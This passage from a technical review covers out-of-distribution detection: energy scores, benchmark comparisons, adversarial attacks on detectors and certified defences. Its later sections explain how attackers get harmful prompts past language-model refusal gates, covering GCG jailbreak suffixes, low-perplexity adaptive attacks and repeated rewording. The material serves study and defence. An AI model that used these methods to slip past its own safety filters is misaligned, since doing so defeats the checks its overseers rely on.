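Liu and colleagues tested the score on a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The foreign images came from six test sets of house numbers, textures and scenes. With thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, softmax confidence accepted 51.04 per cent of foreign ones on average, and the energy score accepted 33.01 per cent. The paper gives the improvement as 18.03%, meaning percentage points. The energy score reduced the number of wrongly accepted foreign images by just over a third.

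Average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 0.909 with softmax confidence to 0.919 with the energy score. It fell on two of the six sets, from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on SVHN. Mahalanobis distance had a higher average AUROC of 0.933, though it accepted slightly more foreign images than the energy score did (37.08 per cent). When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the energy score accepted 73.60 per cent of foreign images, compared with 80.41 per cent for softmax confidence and 54.04 per cent for Mahalanobis distance.

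The energy score's advantage over softmax confidence also depends on the network. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 about as accurately as the WideResNet. On average over six test sets, the energy score accepted 48.24 per cent of foreign images and softmax confidence 37.21 per cent. Two of the six sets are near-distribution, but softmax confidence also did better on SVHN, a set of house numbers, and on textures, which both papers use. On these two sets the energy score did almost equally well with either network, accepting about 35 per cent of house numbers and 52 per cent of textures. Softmax confidence accepted 48.49 per cent of house numbers and 59.28 per cent of textures on the WideResNet, but 25.82 and 34.96 per cent on the ResNet-18. The 2020 gain on these sets therefore came largely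 from the weakness of softmax confidence on the WideResNet.

### Does energy track density?

Liu and colleagues describe energy as "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs. Wu and colleagues write out the link, which is

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{E(x)}{T}-\log Z$$

where *Z* sums *e*<sup>−*E*(*x*, *y*)/*T*</sup> over every possible input and label. For a fixed network, *Z* is the same for all inputs, so ranking them by energy is the same as ranking them by this density. The step is valid, but the density in it is one that the formula itself defines. The same formula would turn any score with a finite *Z* into a density, whether or not real images follow it.

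The argument therefore needs a reason why training should make this density resemble that of the data. The one that Liu and colleagues give concerns the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), with which developers normally train classifiers. A small step that reduces this loss raises the true label's logit in proportion to 1 − *p<sub>y</sub>* and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. Since the true label usually dominates the sum in the energy formula, they conclude that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs overall. If the step acts on the logits directly and has size *η*, the change is approximately

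$$\Delta E\approx-\eta\Big[p_y(1-p_y)-\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2\Big]$$

With three labels and probabilities of 0.8 for the true one and 0.1 for each of the others, the energy falls by 0.14*η*. If the classifier is confidently wrong, with 0.1 for the true label and 0.8 for one of the others, the energy rises by 0.56*η*. So the argument explains why training images that the classifier labels correctly tend to have low energy, but it doesn't establish that foreign images have high energy, because no foreign image appears in the loss. The size of the change also depends only on how confidently the network labels an image, not on how common the image is.

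A more basic problem is that the loss does not depend on the overall level of the logits. If a network adds the same number *c*(*x*) to every logit of an input, the numerator and denominator of the softmax both grow by the factor *e*<sup>*c*(*x*)</sup>. The probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the energy falls by *c*(*x*). If *c* is the same for all inputs, the ranking of inputs stays the same and only the threshold has to move. If *c* varies between inputs, the ranking can change too. For any score, there is a classifier with the same predictions and loss whose energy equals that score. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore cannot by itself make energy track density.

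In practice, training does fix the level of the logits, but for reasons unrelated to density. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the updates to the different labels' weights sum to zero, so the sum of those weights doesn't change. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then pulls that sum towards zero. As a result, the logits of every input average roughly zero. Averaging log *p<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>* + *E* over the labels shows that the energy is then the mean log-probability of all the labels. In such a network, the score contains no information about the input beyond the label probabilities, although it weights them differently from softmax confidence.

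Low energy can also result from ambiguity. Logits of (10, 0, 0) give an energy of about −10.00 and a top probability above 0.999. Logits of (10, 9, 9) give an energy of about −10.55 and a top probability of 0.58. The classifier can hardly label the second input, yet a gate based on energy would treat it as the more familiar of the two. More generally, rearranging the relation between the two scores gives

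$$-E(x)=f_{\max}(x)-\log p_{\max}(x)$$

For a given top logit, energy falls as confidence falls, by up to log *K*, which is 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand. Three logits that average zero could not produce this exact pair, but requiring a zero average hardly matters when there are many labels. For example, the three labels above could be among 1,000, with the other 997 having logits of 0. If the network then subtracts the average logit from each, the energies are −10.03 and −10.55.

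### Training with two margins

Liu and colleagues also propose to train the energy directly. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, computed on familiar images and on a set of known outliers:

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}}))^2\big]$$

The first term penalises familiar images whose energy is above *m*<sub>in</sub>, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below *m*<sub>out</sub>. Because *m*<sub>in</sub> is below *m*<sub>out</sub>, the two terms push the energies of the two groups apart. EUA, the unlearning gate mentioned earlier, likewise trains a language model towards two energy levels.

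The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large scraped collection, with the CIFAR pictures removed. Ten more training passes through the familiar images lowered the average share of foreign images accepted on CIFAR-10 from 33.01 to 3.32 per cent. The share was 8.53 per cent with outlier exposure, an older method that trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels when it sees an outlier. On CIFAR-100, the share was 47.55 per cent with the energy loss and 58.10 per cent with outlier exposure. Classification accuracy barely changed in either case.

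The margins listed in the paper appear to be swapped. It gives −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for *m*<sub>in</sub>, and −15 to −27 for *m*<sub>out</sub>. With −7 and −15, the penalty would be zero if every familiar image had an energy of −7 and every outlier −15, but familiar images should have the lower energy. Wu and colleagues use −25 for familiar images and −7 for outliers. Suitable values also differ between networks, since the cross-entropy loss doesn't fix the level of the energies. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant-disease classifiers, sets the margins from the classifier's own energies on familiar and foreign validation images instead of taking them from the 2020 paper. A version of the loss with one margin, on the difference between the two energies, did not fix the level either. Liu and colleagues found that the difference could be stable while the energies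 themselves did not settle.

The two-margin loss answers the logit-shift objection because adding a number to every logit now changes the loss. But it doesn't turn energy into a measure of density. Suppose that at some input *x*, familiar images have density *p*<sub>in</sub> and the training outliers have density *p*<sub>out</sub>. The energy that minimises the penalty there is

$$E^{*}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,m_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}(x)\,m_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

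A flexible enough network can reach this value without changing its label probabilities. With margins of −25 and −7, an image that is equally common in both collections gets an energy of −16, and one that is nine times as common among the familiar images gets −23.2. The trained energy depends on the ratio of the two densities, much like the likelihood ratios in the previous section. This ratio is ideal for detecting inputs from the same source as the outliers. The penalty does not determine the energy where neither collection has images.

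Wu and colleagues object to the loss for a different reason. *Z* changes as the network trains, so lowering the energy of a familiar image does not necessarily raise its density. They measured considerable fluctuations in *Z* during training. Their own loss uses only the difference between two energies, in which *Z* cancels, and they replace collected outliers with rotated, blurred or otherwise altered copies of familiar images.

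### Errors that better models do not remove

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that changing the scoring rule cannot fix detectors built on classifiers. A classifier of cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane contains one of those features, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Logit-based scores, such as energy and softmax confidence, instead measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Feature-based scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure whether the input's internal representation is far from those of the training data. These scores often identify the source correctly, but Li and colleagues study the cases in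 which they don't.

A small network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95 per cent accuracy and was then tested on dogs. That task had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network's representations of the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

The researchers estimated the best a feature-based score could achieve on four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They trained a linear "oracle" on examples of both familiar and foreign features, which no real detector would have, and it still could not cleanly separate the harder foreign sets from the familiar data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong because a non-linear oracle might do better on the same features.

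Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may not isolate the ones that matter. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average when the foreign images were used to choose how many principal components (the main directions of variation) to keep. But the 32 components that suited ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of other object classes, made the detector worse on textures and plant photographs. A developer therefore can't choose the best number without knowing what the foreign inputs will be.

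Logit-based scores can make familiar images look foreign and foreign images look familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one of the 1,000 objects, and their scores indicated much more uncertainty than those of other familiar images. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. This is the opposite of the error in the three-label example, probably because competing labels usually lower the top logit as well. Every score also performed close to chance on striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 networks, the logit-based scores accepted on average more than 60 per cent of foreign images at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones.

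They also tested BART, a language network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs from two other collections, detectors using the uncertainty scores accepted more than 95 per cent of examples from SNLI and more than 92 per cent from QNLI. A detector that ignored its input would accept 95 per cent. The SNLI result is ambiguous because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training task, so a user may want a network that generalises well to be confident on its sentence pairs.

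The paper then examines the usual remedies:

- **Scale.** Larger networks with more varied training data have richer features, but progress is slow. The largest network in the comparison, a version of DINOv2 pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5 per cent error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD. The best available score did worse than the oracle.
- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These measure how much plausible versions of a model disagree. With more familiar data the versions converge, and foreign inputs don't disappear when they do. In a test with three labels and a Bayesian last layer, detection worsened as the training set grew, until it approached that of an ordinary network.
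- **Outlier training.** A network trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 detected most other object classes better, but not handwritten digits. It also lost more than 10 per cent accuracy on altered images of its own classes. Adding an explicit "other" label worked only for foreign classes that resembled the examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines detected bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice.

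The argument about ensembles is the weakest of these because it assumes that enough familiar data would leave only one possible model. In a large network, many settings of the weights can give the same outputs on every familiar input and different outputs elsewhere, and more familiar data would not rule any of them out. The experiment varied only a single linear layer, which leaves little room for such disagreement.

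No rebuttal of the paper seems to have appeared. The obvious reply is that a score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it agrees with the right measure on the inputs that matter. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Whether they do depends mostly on how closely the out-of-distribution images resemble the in-distribution ones.

### Near and far foreign images

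Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods on common test sets, which they divided into near and far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near sets contain photographs of other objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. These are the AUROCs of three scores that need no extra training:

| Familiar images | Softmax, near | Energy, near | Mahalanobis, near | Softmax, far | Energy, far | Mahalanobis, far |
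|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.587 | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.694 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.619 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.747 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.554 | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.743 |

Energy beats softmax confidence on far images in every row, by up to 0.043. On near images it is slightly ahead for CIFAR-100 and not ahead in any other row. Methods that modify the network's activations before computing the energy show a similar pattern. On ImageNet-1K, the best of them, ASH, raised the far AUROC from 0.895 to 0.957 and the near AUROC from 0.759 to 0.782.

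Part of the gap on ImageNet results from how the test sets were grouped. With 1,000 varied labels, it is hard to say which objects outside them count as near, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well detectors had performed on them. The CIFAR groupings are based on content, and the gap there is smaller. For energy and softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, it is reversed.

Errors in the test sets complicate the comparison further. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), some near-distribution tests label a class as foreign even though the detector's reference data include it. The result may then reflect that contamination rather than the detector's quality. Foreign test sets can also contain familiar objects, and a detector that correctly accepts them appears to have missed foreign inputs.

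In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder and cleaner test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. They re-examined validation photographs that a recent relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators confirmed 655 images of objects outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Because these photographs were collected in the same way as the rest of ImageNet, a detector can't exploit differences in style or source.

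On eight current and older classifiers, the energy score accepted between 67.2 and 88.9 per cent of these out-of-distribution images at the usual threshold. It did better than softmax confidence on seven of the eight. The best of the 168 combinations of classifier and score, a variant of Mahalanobis distance on a network with 6.7 billion parameters, accepted 64.4 per cent. A refusal gate that used this combination at the same threshold would stop about a third of the out-of-distribution images, along with the one in twenty in-distribution images that the threshold is set to refuse.

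With the best score for each test set, EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, accepted 1.2 per cent of images from a set of plant photographs, 16.9 per cent from NINCO, an earlier hand-checked set of near images, and 65.0 per cent from the new set. The new set is probably harder than typical near images, because it consists of pictures that human labellers had already confused with a known class. Its small size explains little of the gap, as the margin of error is below four percentage points.

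Training on altered images can also improve detection of far inputs while worsening detection of near ones. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 classifier using the plain energy score accepted 53.62 per cent of SVHN house numbers and 59.21 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. After training with their difference-based loss, it accepted 8.04 per cent of the house numbers but 69.94 per cent of the photographs.

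Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, such as CLIP, which can compare a photograph with the names of foreign classes as well as familiar ones. Using the best logit-based score for each model, eight such models accepted an average of 77.8 per cent of the 655 images. The average fell to 58.6 per cent when a language model supplied about 20 similar but foreign names for each familiar class, and to 13.8 per cent when the correct names of the foreign objects were given. With the correct names, the best model accepted 6.0 per cent. This supports Li and colleagues' point about relevance, because the features could separate most of the images once the detector had a description of what to look for. It doesn't contradict their finding about features that a classifier never learned, because these models had seen far more than the 1,000 familiar classes.

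## Perturbed images that shift the detector's score

The foreign images in these benchmarks are ordinary pictures that nobody altered to fool a detector. An attacker could slightly change a foreign image so that the detector accepts it, or a familiar image so that the detector rejects it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both attacks with traffic signs. If the detector accepts an altered image of a mailbox, the classifier may label it a stop sign, and if the detector rejects an altered image of a stop sign, the system discards the image and takes no action.

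Let *s*(*x*) be a score that is high for unfamiliar inputs, such as energy or Mahalanobis distance. The attacker adds a change *δ* to the image and looks for

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta)\ \text{ if } x \text{ is foreign,}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta)\ \text{ if } x \text{ is familiar.}$$

For log-likelihood, which is high for familiar inputs, the minimum and maximum are swapped. The bound *ε* limits how much each pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so *ε* = 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. A change this small does not alter the picture's content, so the correct decision stays the same.

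The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes how the score responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, clips the result to the bound and repeats. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that such attacks follow the gradient of the detector's score, whereas attacks on a classifier follow the gradient of its loss. A defence can look strong if its developers test it only against attacks on the classifier. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022), one defended system had a detection AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted its classifier and 0.544 when it targeted the detector.

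### Why results on unaltered images don't help

An attack's success depends on how steeply the detector's score changes around an unaltered image. AUROC on unaltered images doesn't measure this, because it is computed only from the scores of the images themselves.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the energy changes at a rate of 0.05 per unit of each value, an attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the right direction changes the energy by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. That exceeds the gap of 4.08 between the photograph and the house number in Liu and colleagues' illustration. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.09, so a detector can be insensitive to noise and still be easy to attack.

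For likelihood, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, work out the best attack on a normal distribution exactly. If the standard deviation *σ* is the same in every direction, the attacker should push a familiar input straight away from the mean. For an input at distance *r*, a step of total length *ε* lowers the log-likelihood by

$$\frac{2\varepsilon r+\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

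In the 1,000-dimensional standard normal distribution discussed earlier, a typical sample's distance from the mean, *r*, is about 31.6, so a step of length 3 directly away from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by about 99 nats. The log-likelihoods of true samples have a standard deviation of about 22 nats. Moving a sample outward by less than a tenth of its distance from the mean therefore makes it look extremely unusual.

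If the variance differs between directions, a single change meant to work on all inputs should follow the direction in which the data vary least. The same should hold for Mahalanobis distance, which has the same quadratic form, but the attacker would still have to find pixel changes that move the features in that direction.

### How far the scores moved

Chen, Li and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one step, in both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. They tested several detectors, including softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure, but no energy-based detector. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six out-of-distribution datasets, AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.103 for softmax confidence, from 0.885 to 0.325 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.985 to 0.251 for outlier exposure.

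On a traffic-sign dataset, the AUROC for softmax confidence fell less, from 0.985 to 0.733. Although this was still well above chance, the share of foreign images accepted rose from 1.1 to 97.6 per cent when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed changes of 8/255 and also attacked the two groups separately. They didn't test energy either. These are some of their AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight foreign sets:

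| Detector | Unaltered | Familiar altered | Foreign altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, vision transformer | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis distance, vision transformer | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, a defence by Chen, Li and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, the defence that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

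Their conclusion that almost all earlier defences do worse than guessing is true when both groups are altered, but ALOE stays above 0.5 when only one is. For a gate, the "foreign altered" column is usually the most relevant, because attackers control their own inputs but not other users'.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked the energy score of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. For unaltered images on the same benchmark, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 0.900 in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Altering the out-of-distribution images by 2/255 lowered the AUROC to 0.552, and altering them by 8/255 lowered it to 0.032. Altering the in-distribution images instead lowered it to 0.723 and 0.208, respectively. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell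 about as far, from 0.898 to 0.038 with out-of-distribution images altered by 8/255, so energy's modest advantage on unaltered images did not make it more robust to this attack.

Pope and colleagues altered images to lower their likelihood, but report the results in bits per dimension (higher means less likely) rather than AUROC. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.4 bits on unaltered photographs, 6.3 after changes of one pixel step, 14 after two and 320 after four. RealNVP, a second flow model, averaged 2.9 bits on unaltered faces and 5.8 on faces with random noise added. Ten rounds of an attack limited to eight pixel steps raised the average to 14.3, and fifty rounds raised it to 24.9.

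Pope and colleagues perturbed random noise to raise its likelihood. One noise image reached 4.2 bits per dimension, not far from the average for photographs. Glow assigns images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training data even without perturbation.

### Training on altered images

ALOE extends outlier exposure by training the classifier on the worst altered versions of both familiar images and outliers that an inner attack can find. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 1/255, this raised the AUROC under attack from 0.251 with ordinary outlier exposure to 0.913, while the AUROC on unaltered images fell negligibly, from 0.985 to 0.983. The defence was less effective on CIFAR-100, where it reached 0.612 under attack and lowered the AUROC on unaltered images from 0.877 to 0.837.

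Training a detector to withstand larger changes appears to weaken its performance on unaltered images more. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE to withstand changes of 8/255, and its AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was only 0.843, though they also used different out-of-distribution sets. Their own method, ATD, trains a separate discriminator on features from a network whose classifications already resist attack. The discriminator also learns from artificial out-of-distribution features made by a generator and from food photographs, which serve as real outliers. ATD performs better than ALOE on unaltered images, but when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are altered, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.553, barely above chance.

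Pope and colleagues trained flow models on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 photographs altered by eight steps, the resulting Glow model averaged 5.9 bits, compared with two million for the ordinary model. On unaltered photographs, it averaged 3.6 bits, which rose to 4.7 when the training images were all altered.

In their normal-distribution example, training on altered samples leaves the mean unchanged but widens the fitted distribution. This makes the likelihood less sensitive to every change, including the differences that mark an input as foreign. They report no detection rates for the hardened flows, so it is unclear how well these models still separate foreign images from familiar ones.

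### Certified bounds

All these results depend on the attack, since a stronger one might find a change that PGD missed. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks. Out-of-distribution images are a particular problem because a network's output can be constant around them. The gradient is then zero and PGD gets stuck, even if a damaging change exists a little further away.

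*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) avoids this by computing an upper bound on the classifier's confidence that holds for every image within *ε* of an out-of-distribution one. Its method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges at the last layer bound the differences between logits, and therefore the confidence. Training then lowers this confidence bound for a large set of outliers.

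With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the foreign data and *ε* = 0.01 (about two and a half pixel steps), the AUROCs were:

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET, which trains on attacked outliers | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, bound applied to the easiest 80 per cent of outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
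| GOOD, bound applied to all outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A guaranteed AUROC of 0 is an uninformative bound, so ACET's true worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745. GOOD's worst case is known quite precisely, but its strongest guarantee is close to chance, and achieving it lowers ordinary AUROC by 0.143. On an easier task, with house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of 0.981 at *ε* = 0.03 and still reached 0.997 on unaltered images.

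The ranges widen as they pass through more layers, so GOOD works only with rather shallow networks. Meinke and colleagues say it doesn't scale to ImageNet. Their alternative, ProoD, certifies a small separate network that estimates the probability *p*(in | *x*) that an image is familiar, and combines it with an ordinary classifier. With *K* labels, the combined confidence near a foreign image can't exceed

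$$\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(\text{in}\mid x+\delta)+\frac{1}{K}$$

With ten labels and a certified maximum of 0.3, the confidence is at most 0.37, whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier can be any size, and the combination barely reduces accuracy or ordinary detection performance.

Both methods protect only against altered foreign images. Meinke and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an imperceptible change should never make a foreign image familiar, whereas some changes to a familiar image may make it atypical enough to reject. Robustness around familiar images also tends to lower classification accuracy. The certificates cover confidence but not energy, because energy depends on the overall level of the logits and GOOD limits only the differences between them.

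### Rescoring with nearby images

Two recent methods calculate the score from several versions of the input without changing the trained network. PRO, by Chen, Yeh and colleagues, alters the image in a few small gradient steps that lower its familiarity score, and keeps the lowest score it finds. The steps usually lower the scores of foreign images more than those of familiar ones. PRO was designed to better detect ordinary foreign images, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the share accepted from 41.04 to 29.60 per cent. The gain is smaller on ImageNet, where small changes also shift the scores of familiar images considerably.

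ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, adds random noise to 25 copies of the image and takes the median score. If the median already looks familiar enough, the image receives a bonus for scores that vary little between copies. This table compares PRO and ROSS on CIFAR-10, both built on GEN, a score that measures how spread out the label probabilities are:

| Score | Unaltered | Familiar altered, 2/255 | Foreign altered, 2/255 | Familiar altered, 8/255 | Foreign altered, 8/255 |
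|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.903 | 0.720 | 0.569 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| GEN with PRO | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.730 | 0.560 | 0.105 |
| GEN with ROSS | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.569 | 0.543 |

At 2/255, PRO helps more when the attacker alters foreign images (a gain of 0.161, against 0.098 for familiar ones). At 8/255, it helps much more when the attacker alters familiar images, and it barely helps against altered foreign images, which matter most for a gate. PRO helps with altered familiar images probably because their familiarity scores are already low, so its extra steps lower those scores only slightly further, while the scores of the untouched foreign images still drop.

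ROSS protects about equally in both directions but lowers the AUROC on unaltered images by 0.056. More noise increases robustness but lowers that AUROC further, to 0.588 at the largest noise level tested. The 25 copies added only about a fifth to the processing time on a graphics card, which can handle them in parallel. Even with ROSS, the detector accepted 88 per cent of foreign images altered by 8/255. These attacks targeted GEN, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues found that an attack designed to account for the noise was weaker, but Meinke and colleagues' experience is a reason for caution.

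*Energy-Shaped Manifold Projections Enable Adversarial Detection* (2025) adds an output to a network and uses its squared length as an energy. Training makes this energy high for adversarial images and low for unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10 with one class held out as out-of-distribution, the energy separated adversarial images, including those made with PGD, from clean ones, but there was "little OOD rejection of unrelated images". The energy detected tampering, which is a different task from OOD detection. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that a familiar image with a tiny change should still count as familiar.

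### What changes when the input is text

None of these experiments used text, so applying their results to language-model gates is an inference. A token can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so gradients are harder to follow, and replacing even one token may change what the prompt asks for. But an attacker can rephrase a whole prompt or surround it with harmless paragraphs and still ask for the same thing, and no bound like *ε* describes these changes. A certificate could cover a small region around a prompt's embedding, but most points in that region would correspond to no text, and many paraphrases would lie outside it.

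Whether an attacker wants an input to look familiar or unfamiliar also depends on the gate. A harmful prompt has to look familiar to pass a refusal gate such as a perplexity filter, while a question has to look unfamiliar to get past O3, whose gate responds to familiar inputs. Attackers have fewer obvious reasons to make harmless inputs trigger a gate, but someone could flood a review queue with odd conversations to hide one that matters.

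Most of the image attacks required full access to the network. A commercial service may hide both its detector and its score, and some evidence suggests this helps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues developed perturbations against other detectors and then applied them to ATD. With both groups altered, ATD's AUROC was at least 0.865, compared with 0.693 under direct attack. Stoica and colleagues likewise found that attacks without access to the network couldn't reliably degrade ROSS within 8/255. But both tests used hardened detectors, so they provide little evidence about undefended ones. If a gate relies on a public encoder, an attacker may also be able to approximate its scores on their own computer.

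An attacker who can't see the score can still keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a refusal gate, 50 attempts would give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but the attacker learns from each refusal which wording to abandon. An escalation gate that silently queues conversations gives no such feedback, and an unlearning gate may give only an answer that the attacker can't easily distinguish from ignorance.

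## Perplexity filters that refuse prompts

The simplest refusal gate for text needs no separate detector, because any language model can compute a prompt's perplexity. The gate refuses the prompt if the perplexity is above a threshold. Some filters score the whole text at once. Others cut it into windows of *w* tokens, score each window and keep the highest result:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{w}(x)=\max_{W}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i\in W}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

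Here *W* is one window, and the model still predicts each token from everything before it. The scoring model can be the model the filter protects or a smaller one such as GPT-2.

Researchers proposed these filters in 2023 in response to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated attack that appends a string of about 20 tokens to a harmful request. GCG picks tokens only for their effect on the model, so the string usually looks like random fragments of words, code and punctuation.

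Language models assign low probability to GCG strings. If every token were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size of GPT-2's, no model could achieve an average loss below 10.8 nats per token, whereas the loss on ordinary prose is roughly 3. GCG strings are less random than that, and the readable request in front of them lowers the average. Even so, a request of 20 tokens at 3 nats each followed by a string of 20 tokens at 9 nats each averages 6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 403.

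In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts. Nearly 90 per cent had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack was above 200.

### Detection and false refusals in 2023

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a whole-text perplexity filter and one that used 10-token windows on five chat models, each of which scored its own prompts. The windowed filter stopped every GCG prompt, and the whole-text filter let through 1 per cent of them on one model and none on the others.

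They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore accepts all of those requests by design and leaves the model's own training to refuse them. Because no harmless prompts helped to set the threshold, nothing held the false-positive rate to a chosen budget either. These are the shares of harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test of chat models, that each filter flagged:

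| Model | Whole text | Worst window |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

Jain and colleagues considered this refusal rate untenable. They thought a high score could still usefully trigger further checks or help moderators find malicious users, instead of causing a refusal.

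Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for strings that have low perplexity as well as the desired effect. As the search put more weight on low perplexity, its success rate soon fell below that of plain harmful requests with no added string. Some of the resulting prompts almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about a fifth of them passed the windowed one. For the image attacks in the previous section, by contrast, small steps along a gradient were enough. They attributed the difference to the weakness of the text-search methods of the time and warned that it might not last. A year later, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, produced adversarial prompts with perplexity well below that of natural ones.

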